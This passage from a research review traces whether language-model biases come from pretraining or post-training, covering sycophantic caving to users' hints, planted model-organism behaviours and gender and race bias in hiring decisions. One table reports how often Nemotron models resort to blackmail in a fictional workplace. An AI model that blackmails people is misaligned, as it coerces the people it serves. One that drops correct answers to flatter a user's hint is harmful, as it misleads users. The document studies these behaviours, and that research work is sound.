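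One of the 32 biases is a tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. On valid arguments, the base models showed almost none of this bias, scoring 0.04 for OLMo and −0.03 for T5. After their usual fine-tuning, they scored −0.32 and 0.50, respectively. Most models fine-tuned on the other model's instruction data still had the direction of bias associated with their base model. A base model can therefore influence how a bias develops without first showing that bias in its answers. Itzhak and colleagues describe this as a latent bias, but they measured only the models' answers. The base models' activations might have contained the bias already, or the same examples might have changed the two networks differently.

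### A blind test with matched base models

None of these experiments directly tests whether comparing activations can identify the phase a bias came from. The best test would plant the same bias at different points in otherwise identical training runs:

1. Make two versions of a base model. Add documents that teach the bias to one version's pretraining data, and neutral documents of the same length to the other's.
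2. Give both versions the same post-training. Then repeat it with examples of the bias mixed into the normal data.
3. Adjust the amount of biased data so that the biased tuned models show the bias equally often. Choose a bias that the base models don't show in their answers, since otherwise a few prompts would reveal its origin.
4. Give investigators each base model with its tuned version, but not the training history. Ask them where the bias came from, and have them commit to their method and thresholds in advance.

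| Bias taught in pretraining | Bias taught in post-training | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Pretraining |
| No | Yes | Post-training |
| Yes | Yes | Both |
| No | No | Neither |

Suppose investigators receive 12 pairs, each drawn at random from the four rows. If they guessed, they would get three right on average, and seven or more only about 1.4% of the time. The test should also cover several biases and random seeds, because the results of Szablewski and colleagues varied so much.

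Training two large models from scratch would be expensive, and Itzhak and colleagues call it unrealistic. A cheaper approximation is to add the documents in a short extra phase at the end of pretraining. Nutter and colleagues did this with two copies of the base version of Qwen3-14B. They trained one on documents about concern for animal welfare mixed with ordinary text, and the other, the control, only on ordinary text. They then gave both copies the same post-training on 200,000 examples. On a 100-point scale for the planted behaviour, the first copy scored 46 and the control scored 29.

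Nutter and colleagues' experiment is close to the first half of the proposed test, but they compared the models' behaviour and did not ask blind investigators to find the bias's origin from activations. Szablewski and colleagues did use a blind investigator, but they planted every quirk during or after post-training. It would be feasible to combine the two designs for models of this size. The combined test would still be easier than many real cases, because a bias from a short final phase may leave a clearer trace than one learned gradually from trillions of tokens.

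Post-training can also weaken what researchers trained into a model earlier. Nutter and colleagues measured how often each model in a released pair of 120-billion-parameter Nemotron models resorted to blackmail in a fictional workplace. One of the two had trained on documents describing good values before post-training.

| Checkpoint | With the values documents | Control |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before SFT | 0% | 19% |
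| After SFT | 31.5% | 37% |
| After RL | 32.5% | 45% |

Grafting would produce model organisms for calibration with much less compute, but it adds the planted behaviour after post-training has finished. A grafted model therefore can't be used to test how post-training changes something learned earlier, which the calibration needs to do. When Nutter and colleagues grafted the effect of the values documents onto the control model after RL, the resulting model resorted to blackmail in only 0.2% of runs.

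## A worked case: whether following a user's hint comes from pretraining

Researchers have studied giving in to a user's hint inside both base and tuned models, and their results seem to conflict. In July 2026, Gupta and colleagues concluded that this bias comes largely from post-training. In October, Gupta, Zhang and Jin concluded that the attention heads behind it already exist after pretraining. Much of the conflict comes from the prompt format and the labels used to train the probe.

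### The cues and the scoring

Both studies used a benchmark by Chua and colleagues that pairs multiple-choice questions with versions containing a cue. In the table, B stands for the wrong option that the cue favours.

| Cue | What it adds to the prompt | Role in the October study |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested answer | A user's remark such as "I think the answer is B" | Main tests |
| Prior commitment | A made-up earlier turn in which the assistant chose B | Main tests |
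| Distractor fact | An irrelevant fact that points towards B | Main tests |
| Wrong example | A worked example with a wrong answer | Main tests |
| Distractor argument | A plausible but irrelevant argument for B | Extra check |
| Spurious pattern | Worked examples in which a surface feature goes with the cued letter | Extra check |
| Hindsight pattern | Worked examples that follow a pattern of hindsight bias | Not used |

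In both studies, the models mostly had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. The researchers took the most probable letter at the last token of the prompt as the answer. In July, they labeled a pair of prompts "caved" if the model was right without the cue but chose the cued letter with it, and "kept" if the model was right both times. They left out all other pairs.

### The July result

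Gupta and colleagues gave the same prompts to the base and tuned models of five families. The last two columns of the table show the number of caved pairs divided by the total number of caved and kept pairs.

| Family | Base: caved pairs | Tuned: caved pairs | Base: share caved | Tuned: share caved |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | 5,953 | 0.3% | 47% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 62 | 5,222 | 1.6% | 32% |
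| Mistral-7B | 95 | 5,626 | 6.6% | 50% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 280 | 7,146 | 7.6% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5,580 | 3,677 | 54% | 24% |

Four of the five base models caved on only 0.2% to 4% as many pairs as their tuned versions did. Getting fewer questions right doesn't fully explain this gap, because the Llama base model kept its correct answer on 3,162 pairs and caved on 11. But some cues were almost impossible to test. With distractor arguments, the base models other than Qwen's rarely gave a readable answer letter, and OLMo's had no usable pairs.

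For each cue, the researchers then computed a difference-of-means direction for caving in the tuned model. On datasets left out of the calculation, these directions separated prompts where the model caved from prompts where it kept its answer, with an average AUROC of 0.69 to 0.82, depending on the model. Subtracting the directions restored the correct answer in 7% to 20% of caved cases, compared with under 5% for a random direction. The directions therefore affect the answer, but most of the caving remained at the subtraction strengths used. The researchers had limited those strengths to protect correct answers.

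### The base-probe protocol

Most base models caved too rarely to build a direction from their own behaviour. Gupta and colleagues solved this by borrowing the tuned model's labels:

1. Record the prompts on which the tuned model caved and those on which it kept the right answer.
2. Run the base model on the same prompts and save its activations at the last token.
3. Build a direction from the base activations using the tuned model's labels, and test it on a dataset left out of step 3.
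4. Repeat the test on the same questions without the cue.
5. Subtract the uncued AUROC from the cued one.

The control without the hint is needed because a tuned model may give in to the hint mostly on harder questions. A probe on the base model could then predict when the tuned model gives in by detecting question difficulty, even if the hint had no effect on the base model.

The remaining gap was between +0.01 and +0.09 in the four families whose base models rarely caved, and for Mistral it was indistinguishable from zero. In the tuned models, the directions scored 0.20 to 0.31 above random ones. The base and tuned directions were almost at right angles, with average cosine similarities of 0.04 to 0.10. The table shows the AUROC for each cue, averaged over the same four families. The researchers calculated the gaps before rounding.

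| Cue | Tuned model | Base model | Base model, uncued | Gap in base model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Suggested answer | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.54 | +0.17 |
| Distractor argument | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.54 | +0.05 |
| Spurious pattern | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.48 | +0.04 |
| Distractor fact | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.54 | +0.03 |
| Wrong example | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.50 | +0.02 |
| Prior commitment | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.53 | −0.02 |

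Only the explicit suggestion was clearly detectable in the base models' activations. Gupta and colleagues suggest that pretraining may teach a model to recognize such a cue, while post-training increases the cue's influence on the answer.

For explicit suggestions, base and tuned models differ less than the headline figures suggest, because those figures compare the tuned models with random directions and the base models with the stricter uncued control. Measured against chance, the base models scored 0.20 and the tuned models 0.33. For the other five cues, the base models averaged 0.04 and the tuned models 0.23, so that difference remains large.

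Even within the tuned Llama model, directions for the same cue built from different datasets had an average cosine similarity of only 0.47, so a value near 1 between the base and tuned directions was unlikely. The base and tuned directions are still much less similar than 0.47.

In OLMo 2, the share of correctly answered questions on which the model caved rose from 5.3% in the base model to 57.7% after SFT. The directions found after SFT had an average cosine similarity of 0.83 with those of the final model and predicted caving about as well. This suggests that SFT produced most of the change, although the evidence comes from a single training pipeline.

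### What the Qwen exception shows

Qwen's base model followed the user's hint more often than its tuned version did, possibly because of its pretraining data. According to Qwen's technical report, the developers used earlier instruction-tuned Qwen models to filter the data and to write some of the synthetic text. Gupta and colleagues mention this explanation but could not test it by comparing checkpoints.

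The Qwen base model caved on more than half of the pairs in the table, so it clearly had the bias. Yet the base probe's gap was −0.03, not significantly different from zero. A null result from this probe therefore doesn't show that a base model lacks the bias.

The borrowed labels could explain this, because they mark the questions where the tuned model caves, and the base model may cave on different ones. Suppose a base model caves on questions 1 to 50 out of 100, and its tuned version caves on questions 26 to 75. The base model then caves on half of the questions where the tuned model caves and half of those where it doesn't, so even a probe that perfectly detected the base model's own caving would score 0.5 on the tuned model's labels. This concern is realistic, since Huang and Cai found that base models predict little about which questions a released model caves on.

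### The October result

In October, Gupta and colleagues studied individual attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 of them. They replaced a head's output at the last token with its output from the uncued prompt and checked whether the correct answer returned. They ranked the heads this way and then patched the best eight together.

In the tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2 9B, these eight heads reversed 69% to 92% of caved answers, pooled over four cue types. Random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8%. In the two models tested on cue types not used to choose the heads, the heads still reversed 60% to 98% of the caving that the omitted cue type caused. In Qwen2.5-14B, the effect was more spread out across heads, and the top eight reversed only 44%.

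The same heads can produce different vectors for different cues, because a head's output depends on its input. This is compatible with the July finding that different cues have different directions, with an average cosine similarity of only about 0.07 in the tuned Llama model. The July steering results already suggested some overlap between cues. In Llama, a direction built for another cue restored 21.9% of the correct answers, compared with 29.2% for the cue's own direction.

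The researchers tested whether post-training had built cue-following into the weights of attention heads linked to caving. For six of these heads, they copied the base model's query and output weights into the SFT checkpoint of Tülu 3. Query weights help determine what a head attends to, and output weights help determine what it writes. Three of the heads attend mainly to the cued letter, and the other three reversed many caved answers when patched. Across these and related copies, the caving rate was 81% to 82%, compared with 80% before copying. In Gemma-2 2B, caving fell from 100% to between 95% and 99%.

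The copied heads still received their inputs from the tuned model's other layers, so this result shows only that their query and output weights do not account for the change. In a positive control, copying the SFT checkpoint's first 12 layers into the base model raised caving in chat format from 21% to 90%, and accuracy without a cue from 3% to 72%. This suggests that some of the change lies in those early layers, which affected both whether the model could answer in chat format and whether it caved.

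The evidence about heads in the base models is less direct, because the researchers did not patch single heads there. They did reset whole attention layers in five pairs of base and tuned models. Resetting the most effective layer removed an average of 51% of caving in the base models and 54% in the tuned ones, with wide uncertainty for each model.

### How the prompt format changes the comparison

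Gupta and colleagues then compared base and tuned models in chat format and in plain text. Each comparison used only questions that both models answered correctly without the cue, which left 31 to 207 questions in chat format and 93 to 294 in plain text. The table shows the percentage of these questions on which each model changed its answer to follow the cue.

| Model | Chat: base | Chat: tuned | Plain text: base | Plain text: tuned |
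|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.0 | 62.2 | 69.9 | 62.4 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 2.0 | 37.3 | 70.5 | 25.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0 | 47.5 | 75.1 | 58.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.9 | 14.5 | 50.8 | 19.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 20.5 | 14.8 | 24.8 | 7.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 19.4 | 77.4 | 33.1 | 43.0 |

In chat format, post-training seems to create the tendency to cave to a user's hint in the Gemma and Llama models. In plain text, their base models cave on about 70% to 75% of questions, and post-training lowers that share in Gemma-2 9B and Llama. OLMo 2 is the only model that caves more after post-training in both formats, but its increase in plain text is not significant when the researchers score the written answers instead of the letter probabilities.

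Four of the base models answered only 11% to 16% of the questions correctly in chat format. Low accuracy can't fully explain the lack of caving, because the Llama and Gemma-2 2B base models never caved even on the questions they answered correctly. A model that favours the same letter whatever the question would produce this pattern, because it would sometimes be right by luck and a cue would never change its answer. Whatever the cause, a lack of caving in this format is weak evidence of how the model responds to a cue it can use.

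Yao and colleagues distinguish how strongly a cue pushes a model from how firmly the model holds its answer, but this distinction probably doesn't explain the low rates in July. Base models usually hold their answers less firmly, so the same push should make them switch to the hinted answer more often, as it did in plain text. Yao and colleagues' set-up does suggest a practical fix, which is to start the assistant's turn with "Answer:". When they did this, the letter a model wrote nearly always matched its most probable letter, in both formats.

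### Turning on caving in chat format

Very little fine-tuning was enough to make a base model follow users' hints in chat format. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama base model for 50 steps on 200 generic assistant examples that contained no cues. It then gave the cued answer on 86% to 94% of the test prompts, compared with 80% for the Tülu 3 SFT checkpoint, whose training data contained 939,000 examples. Even fine-tuning on 200 coding examples raised the figure to between 81% and 91%.

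These percentages are high partly because the test used questions on which Meta's Instruct model had already caved. But on questions chosen without regard to any model's answers, the 200 generic examples also made the base model about as responsive to cues as the SFT checkpoint. The eight heads from Meta's Instruct model reversed 54% to 73% of the new caving, while random heads reversed at most 3%. This is good evidence that generic training made the model use heads it already had.

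The researchers also changed the base model's behaviour without training it, by adding eight unrelated dialogue turns before the question. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on 383 prompts that the researchers chose before running any model. Susceptibility is the average rise in the probability of the cued answer.

| Model and format | Correct without cue | Caved, of those correct without cue | Susceptibility |
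|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Base, plain text | 48% | 77% of 183 | +0.31 |
| Base, chat | 3% | 0% of 11 | +0.06 |
| Base, chat after eight dialogue turns | 25% | 46% of 97 | +0.14 |
| Base, chat after the same text without speaker roles | 14% | 0% of 53 | +0.04 |
| Tülu 3 SFT, chat | 56% | 63% of 216 | +0.47 |

The same base model can therefore cave often or almost never, depending on the format. The speaker roles seem to matter, because the same text had no such effect without them. However, the dialogue turns also helped the model answer correctly. The turns had a much weaker effect in Gemma-2 2B.

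Neutral training data may also pass on sycophancy independently of its format. Blank and colleagues found that preference training on neutral data could make OLMo 3 more sycophantic, depending on the ratio between the sycophancy rates of the two models that generated the data. The 200 assistant examples could have had a similar influence if sycophantic models wrote some of the answers, although Blank and colleagues studied preference training, not SFT. The dialogue turns and the caving in plain text are stronger evidence for a pretrained mechanism because they involve no new training.

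### How RL strengthened the response

Gupta and colleagues also tested whether the final RL stage changed the response to cues in Tülu 3 and OLMo 2. Susceptibility was higher after RL than at the DPO checkpoint in 12 of 13 tests, and 11 of the increases were significant after correction for multiple tests. The increases were modest, between 0.009 and 0.116. The exception was Tülu 3 70B, where RL had changed the weights about 1/45 as much as in the 8B model.

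To find out where this change occurred, the researchers swapped attention patterns between the DPO and RL checkpoints. An attention pattern records how much each token draws on every earlier token. In six middle layers, each checkpoint used the patterns that the other had produced on the same prompt, while all its weights stayed the same. They measured the share of the difference that the swap transferred:

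M = (susceptibility after the swap − original susceptibility) / (other checkpoint's susceptibility − original susceptibility)

For example, if susceptibility is 0.36 after RL and 0.30 after DPO, and the swap lowers the RL checkpoint's susceptibility to 0.318, then M = −0.042 / −0.06 = 0.7. For suggested answers, M was between 0.61 and 0.73 in both pipelines, whichever checkpoint received the patterns.

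The control results were less clear. In Tülu 3, two random sets of layers transferred 63% to 74% of the difference, so the result did not meet a criterion the researchers had set in advance. Both sets included a layer containing one of the most important heads for caving. The researchers then drew 20 new random sets per pipeline, excluding the layers already linked to caving, and all transferred less than 30%. This supports a role for the middle layers, but they designed the second control after seeing the first results.

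The same layers already affected susceptibility in the base models. Increasing the Llama base model's attention to the cue in these layers from zero to four times its normal level raised susceptibility from 0.05 to 0.23. RL therefore seems to have strengthened a response that the base model could already produce.

### How both sets of measurements can hold

The July probe measured a direction at the last token, in chat format, with labels from the tuned model. The October experiments tested attention heads and layers, and also used a format in which the base models could answer. A base model could have heads that follow cues but barely use them in chat format. Its last-token activations would then contain little information about the cue, and a weak signal from a probe trained on them would be accurate.

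The October results weaken the July conclusion that models' susceptibility to cues comes more from post-training than from pretraining. Most of the base models caved often in plain text, so they could already follow a cue before post-training. Gupta and colleagues suggest that comparisons in chat format, including the July study, can make it look as if post-training built the mechanism. The jump after SFT in OLMo 2 probably also reflects the model learning to answer in chat format. In plain text, caving rose only from 33% in the base model to 43% in the final one.

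Part of the July conclusion still stands. For most of these models, post-training made caving common in the format people use with assistants. It also affects how strong the bias becomes. Meta's Instruct model and Tülu 3 8B start from the same base model, but Meta's was less susceptible by 0.15 to 0.16. The July evidence that different cues have different directions in the tuned models also doesn't depend on how the base models behave.

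The case for pretraining is strongest for cues that point to a particular answer. Yao and colleagues found that post-training was mainly responsible for models giving up their answer when a user only asks "Are you sure?" In October, patching the attention heads that carry cues reversed 75% of such retractions in Gemma-2 2B but only 44% in Llama. However, the user's challenge in that test came with a scripted assistant reply that sometimes named another option.

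### Other studies of shared heads

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) compared heads in base and tuned models more directly in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*. They found that heads in earlier layers carry the user's stated opinion, while heads in later layers retrieve the answer. To tell the two groups apart, they also swapped the letters attached to two options. This changes the correct letter without adding an opinion, so only the answer-retrieving heads should matter.

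In Llama-3.1-8B, 7 of the 10 strongest opinion heads and 9 of the 10 strongest answer heads were the same in the base and tuned models. This supports the October finding that post-training did not build the mechanism from scratch. The tuned model's 10 strongest opinion heads had an average effect of 0.116, compared with 0.051 for the same heads in the base model. The answer heads had an effect of about 0.12 in both models.

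This probably exaggerates how much post-training strengthened the opinion heads. Selecting the strongest heads in the tuned model favours that model, and across all the early heads the increase was closer to a third. Chen and colleagues also gave the base model plain text and the tuned model chat-formatted text, so the format may account for part of the difference. When the user expressed doubt without naming an answer, only 4 of the 10 strongest early heads were the same as for a stated opinion, which again suggests that pushback works differently.

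*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) identified heads that respond both to false statements and to users' mistaken beliefs. In Gemma-2 2B, switching them off raised sycophancy from 28% to 81% and left factual accuracy almost unchanged. These heads seem to help the model avoid agreeing with mistaken users, whereas patching the heads in the October study reduced caving, so we should not treat the two sets as the same mechanism.

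Pandey also reports that this overlap exists before post-training. In the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the two tasks shared 7 of their top 15 heads, when fewer than one would be expected by chance. But this is only one base model, and it belongs to the family that was the exception in July. A comparison of two 70B Llama models with the same base weights is more informative about what post-training leaves in place. Sycophancy was 39% in Llama 3.1 and 3.5% in Llama 3.3, but the tasks shared 57 of their top 72 heads in Llama 3.1 and 51 in Llama 3.3. So a large change in behaviour can leave much of the underlying set of heads intact.

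### How far the October evidence reaches

Most of the evidence concerns multiple-choice questions. When models answered trivia questions in their own words, patching the October heads reversed only 15.6% of caved answers in Gemma-2 2B and 7.1% in Llama. The result for Llama was barely better than that for the best random set of heads, so the October heads may explain little of the sycophancy in ordinary conversation.

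The letter probabilities are also less reliable for base models. For most of the tuned models checked, the most probable letter matched the written answer on 94% to 100% of prompts. For base models in plain text, it usually matched on 60% to 93%, and on only 56% for Gemma-2 2B. Scoring the written answers instead did not reverse any plain-text difference between base and tuned models, so the mismatch affects the size of those differences more than their direction.

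The experiments on heads used models with at most 14 billion parameters, and the attention swaps covered one pair of checkpoints in each of two pipelines. Gupta and colleagues report that their results failed 13 criteria set in advance. Most of these concern how specific or large an effect was, including the first control for the attention swap. The failures weaken the detailed account of how RL changed the models more than they weaken the basic finding that base models follow a user's hint in plain text.

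### The test that would decide

The most useful next test would build a direction from the base model's own caving, in a format that both models can handle. Of the 383 prompts above, the Llama base model answered 183 correctly in plain text and caved on about 140 of those. That is enough for a first attempt, although more examples where the model kept its answer would help.

Researchers would build the direction from the base model's activations on prompts where it caved to the cue and prompts where it kept its answer. They would then give the tuned model new prompts with a cue and reset its activations along that direction to their values without the cue. They would measure the share of caved answers that become correct again, and compare it with the effect of using the tuned model's own direction, using random directions, and doing the same intervention in the base model.

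If the base direction worked about as well in the tuned model as that model's own direction, that would be strong evidence that the tuned model still uses a representation it learned in pretraining. If it worked only in the base model, pretraining probably supplied the heads, but post-training changed what they write or how later layers use it. If it failed in the base model too, the direction would not have captured that model's caving, and we could not tell from this test where the bias came from.

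## What the comparisons show about social bias

Most evidence on gender, race and political bias comes from models' answers or from the probabilities they assign to certain words. Only two of the new studies below also compare activations before and after post-training, and neither tests whether an association in the base model causes a biased decision in the tuned model. The behavioural results also seem to conflict. Stereotyped associations look much the same in base and tuned models, but preferences for certain groups in hiring are much stronger after post-training.

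### Stereotyped associations change little

In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) tested gender stereotypes with WinoBias, a set of sentences that each contain two occupations and a pronoun. The model has to decide which occupation the pronoun refers to. For each of 40 occupations, the researchers measured how much more often the model chose it when the pronoun was male than when it was female. The correlation between the base and instruction-tuned models' scores was 0.99 for Mistral 7B and 0.98 for Falcon 40B. The average size of the bias fell from 41% to 34% in Mistral and from 31% to 29% in Falcon.

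This is good evidence that the tuned models kept the base models' associations, but most of such a high correlation can come from both models distinguishing mostly male occupations from mostly female ones. Half of the occupations fall in each group. Suppose two models score the male group around +40 and the female group around −40, and scores within each group vary with a standard deviation of 10. Even if that variation is unrelated between the models, the correlation would be 40² / (40² + 10²) = 0.94.

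Sivakumar and colleagues also found that attention heads in the tuned Mistral model behaved almost identically under two prompt formats. They did not compare these heads with those of the base model, so the finding doesn't show whether the tuned model inherited its bias. In the tuned model, replacing the outputs of the ten most biased heads with their averages lowered the bias from 34% to 27%. Repeating this in the base model would show whether the same heads matter there. The best internal evidence for inherited stereotypes is still Shrivastava and Holtzman's finding that base-model probes often predicted tuned models' outputs about occupations.

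Dialect bias also appears before post-training. In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) gave models tweets in African American English and Standard American English, followed by words such as "He is". They then compared the probabilities of various personality traits and jobs. For tweets with matched meanings, the score for a trait t is:

q(t) = average of log [p(t | African American English) / p(t | Standard American English)]

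The base version of Llama 3 8B associated both very unfavourable and very favourable traits more with African American English, and neutral ones more with Standard American English. Almost every model in the study also linked African American English to less prestigious jobs. This link was clear only when the tweets in the two dialects differed in meaning, so the tweets' topics may explain part of it.

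Barnhart and colleagues then trained the base models on preference data with three methods. The pattern across traits barely changed, while associations with explicit racial labels changed more. This result shows that the dialect bias predates post-training, but it is weaker evidence that post-training can't remove the bias, because most of the runs were short and used general data on helpfulness and harmlessness, which provided little training signal for changing how the models treat dialects.

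### Hiring preferences become stronger

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven tuned models on hiring, loan and university admission decisions. They changed one attribute of an application at a time and looked for attributes that affected the decision but rarely appeared in the models' written reasoning. In the six models they counted, all 22 gender effects favoured women and all 21 effects of race or ethnicity favoured minority-associated groups. These 43 effects are not independent, because several variations often tested the same bias in the same model. The hiring effects were typically 3 to 5 percentage points.

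One possible explanation is that safety training overcorrects for discrimination. Arcuschin and colleagues say they have no direct evidence for this hypothesis, and suggest testing it by comparing base and tuned models or by varying the occupation.

In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) gave each model 70,800 pairs of résumés across 177 occupations. Each résumé stated the candidate's gender, race and disability status, and the model had to choose between two candidates with different qualifications. They then used a regression to estimate how much each attribute changed the log-odds of selection.

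The table shows results for ten matched pairs of base and tuned models. The last two columns convert each effect into months of work experience by dividing it by the effect of one extra year and multiplying by 12.

| Attribute | Base | Tuned | Increase in size | Base, in months | Tuned, in months |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Female | +0.026 | +0.126 | 396% | +3.3 | +3.8 |
| Black | +0.019 | +0.096 | 413% | +2.4 | +2.9 |
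| Disabled | −0.035 | −0.087 | 152% | −4.4 | −2.6 |
| One more year of work experience | +0.094 | +0.399 | 326% | 12 | 12 |

All three effects had the same sign in the base models, so post-training amplified them rather than creating them. Much of the amplification reflects a stronger response to nearly everything on the résumé after post-training, including qualifications, which had explained almost none of the base models' choices. When the effects are expressed as equivalent amounts of work experience, the advantages for female and Black candidates grew by only about a fifth, and the penalty for disabled candidates shrank by two fifths. Using any of the other four qualifications in the study instead gives results in the same direction.

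The log-odds still matter in practice because they determine which of two equally qualified candidates gets the job. But a base model that mostly guesses can't show a strong preference, so its small effects are weak evidence that it had little bias. The results are consistent with overcorrection, but also with post-training making an existing preference more visible.

### What the activations add

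Wang and colleagues also compared activations in Olmo-3-32B. They started with two candidates labelled male, White and non-disabled, then changed one label for the first candidate. At each layer, they took the resulting change in the last token's activation and measured how far it pointed towards the output "1" rather than "2". Positive values mean the new label favoured the first candidate.

Post-training barely changed these values in the early layers. By the final layer, it had raised them by 0.267 for gender and 0.440 for race, and lowered them by 0.083 for disability. This helps locate where the base and tuned models diverge, but the final-layer result nearly restates the models' answers. The researchers measured only how the activations pointed towards an answer, without intervening on them. In the earlier layers, a model could also link gender to competence along another direction,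 which this measure would miss.

The study by Fuentes and Mueller comes closer to measuring such a link. Their main experiments used tuned models, but in an appendix they applied the same expertise score to the base versions. Instruction tuning generally raised the scores without much changing the order of the demographic groups, although Gemma-2 9B gave lower scores to White users after tuning. Differences in the answers' reading level grew more, especially between users of different ages and education levels. This suggests that the tuned models inherited some associations from their base versions and that post-training made their answers depend more on who was asking. However, the researchers did not test whether the expertise direction affects the base models' answers, and the differences by race and gender remain uncertain.

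Their hiring experiment is also inconclusive. It found no significant differences by race or gender in the tuned models' hiring rates or expertise scores. But with only 111 résumés per group, the 95% interval for a typical Gemma-2 2B hiring rate extended about 9 percentage points either way, so the experiment could easily have missed effects as large as those Arcuschin and colleagues found.

There is less evidence on political bias, and all of it comes from models' behaviour or training data. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (Weeber, Hinz and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Faulborn and colleagues in which base models were often fairly neutral and tuned models leaned further left. It also cites Ceron and colleagues (2026), who found that pretraining data already reflect political orientations. Neither result shows whether a base model has an internal political preference that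 post-training brings out. The political latents that Jiralerspong and Bricken found don't show this either, because they came from two tuned models.

### How both results can be true

Associating an occupation with one gender is different from preferring to hire people of that gender. WinoBias tests which person in a sentence a model links a pronoun to, while a hiring task tests which candidate it selects. A model could associate engineering with men and still favour a woman who applies for an engineering job.

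The hiring data from Wang and colleagues show signs of both an existing stereotype and a new preference added by post-training. In the base models, women had a larger advantage in occupations where they make up a larger share of workers. At average wages and employment, the coefficients imply an advantage of about zero in the occupation with the smallest share of women and 0.05 in the one with the largest. After post-training, these figures were about 0.11 and 0.15. Post-training therefore added an advantage for women across all occupations without significantly changing the difference between occupations. However, that difference is not statistically distinguishable from zero in the post-trained models, so the data only suggest that the stereotype persisted.

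Weeber and colleagues found a similar contrast between tests. They asked models to rate fictional people, such as applicants for a flat, whose attributes varied. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B rated trans women 0.18 points lower than men on a five-point scale, and human respondents rated them 0.21 points lower. The tuned version rated them 0.05 points higher than men. Other model families did not show this reversal, and many of the base models' answers were unusable.

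The same tuned models still gave stereotyped answers on BBQ, a benchmark of questions about social groups. Some BBQ questions don't contain enough information to answer, so the right choice is "unknown". Weeber and colleagues suggest that explicit group labels trigger socially desirable answers learned in post-training, much as Gemma-2 2B's stereotype latent responds to prejudiced requests. They did not examine activations to test this.

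BBQ scores are also hard to compare between base and tuned models. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bias Scores*, show that the score on these ambiguous questions is a product of two things:

score = c × (2p − 1)

Here c is the share of questions for which the model names a group instead of choosing "unknown", and p is the share of those answers that fit the stereotype. If p is 0.7, a model that names a group 60% of the time scores 0.24 and one that does so 10% of the time scores 0.04, even though the groups they name fit the stereotype equally often. A model that chooses at random has p = 0.5 and scores zero, so a low score for a base model may only mean it was guessing.

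This may explain why, in Weeber and colleagues' tests, the BBQ score rose after tuning in Mistral 7B (from 2.2 to 11.9 on a scale of 100) and Llama 3.1 8B (from 2.3 to 8.6) but fell in Qwen3 8B (from 12.0 to 4.3). More generally, Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Silenced Biases* that a model's refusals can hide associations that remain in its activations.

### Designing an internal test for a hiring bias

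OLMo 3 would be a good model for studying whether a tuned model's preference for female software engineers came from pretraining, because its intermediate checkpoints and post-training data are public. Researchers would need to find out whether gender changes the model's estimate of a candidate's suitability, and whether that change affects its decision.

1. Write matched résumés. The two versions should differ only in the candidate's gender. Put the hiring instruction before the résumé, because a token's activation can only reflect the text that precedes it. If changing the gender flips 10% of decisions, detecting a 3-point difference with 80% probability takes about 870 pairs.
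2. Check that both models can do the task. Give the base model a few worked examples, balanced by gender and outcome. If it doesn't prefer better-qualified candidates, its lack of a gender preference means little.
3. Extract a suitability direction. Compare strong and weak résumés for the same job with the same gender. Take the activations at the end of the résumé, before the model has to answer. Vary which word means "hire", so that the direction doesn't simply represent "yes".
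4. Measure the link to gender. Calculate how far changing the gender moves the activation along the suitability direction.
5. Test the effect on decisions. Reset that movement and check whether the hiring preference changes.

A direction from male to female résumés would not work in step 3, because it would mostly represent gender. Even a suitability direction might overlap with gender, so step 4 needs a control. Researchers can give the model the same résumés with a different task, such as reformatting the dates, and subtract the shift they find there:

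link = s · (h_F − h_M) when hiring − s · (h_F − h_M) when reformatting

Here s is the suitability direction, and h_F and h_M are the activations for the female and male versions. If the shift is 0.30 when hiring and 0.25 when reformatting, the link is only 0.30 − 0.25 = 0.05. Subtracting the reformatting shift could remove too much if the model judges candidates even when it only has to reformat their dates. Researchers should therefore also repeat the measurement after removing from s any overlap with a gender direction extracted from texts unrelated to work.

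For step 5, they would combine patching with steering as described earlier, running the female version with the male version's value along s.

If the advantage for women then falls from 0.126 to 0.050 in log-odds, the suitability direction accounts for about 60% of that advantage. Ordinary steering would be less informative. Fuentes and Mueller lowered Llama-3-8B's hiring rate from 95% to 41% by steering it away from expertise. But without steering, the candidates the model rejected often had higher expertise scores than those it accepted.

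Researchers should compare the reset with random directions, as they would for other interventions. They should also check that the model still answers and still prefers better-qualified candidates. When Li and colleagues removed a stereotype direction from Qwen2.5-7B, the model switched to "unknown" on 21% of a sample of questions that had a known answer. A similar intervention in a hiring task could seem to reduce bias just by making the model less likely to decide.

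Researchers would run the test on both models, using each model's own direction and then the other's. The main possibilities are:

| Shift in estimated suitability for women | Effect of the reset on the preference for women | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Upward in both models | Weakens it in both | The tuned model inherited a link that the base model already used |
| Upward in both models | Weakens it only in the tuned model | The link existed, but post-training made decisions depend on it |
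| Upward only in the tuned model | Weakens it in the tuned model | Post-training built the link, if the base model passed the check in step 2 |
| Downward in both models | Strengthens it in the tuned model | An inherited stereotype persists, but a separate preference outweighs it |
| None in either model | No change | The preference does not depend on estimated suitability |

In the last case, the tuned model might be reacting directly to the gender label. Researchers could test this by replacing the full activations at the label's tokens with those from the male version, then tracing which later layers and heads carry the difference to the answer.
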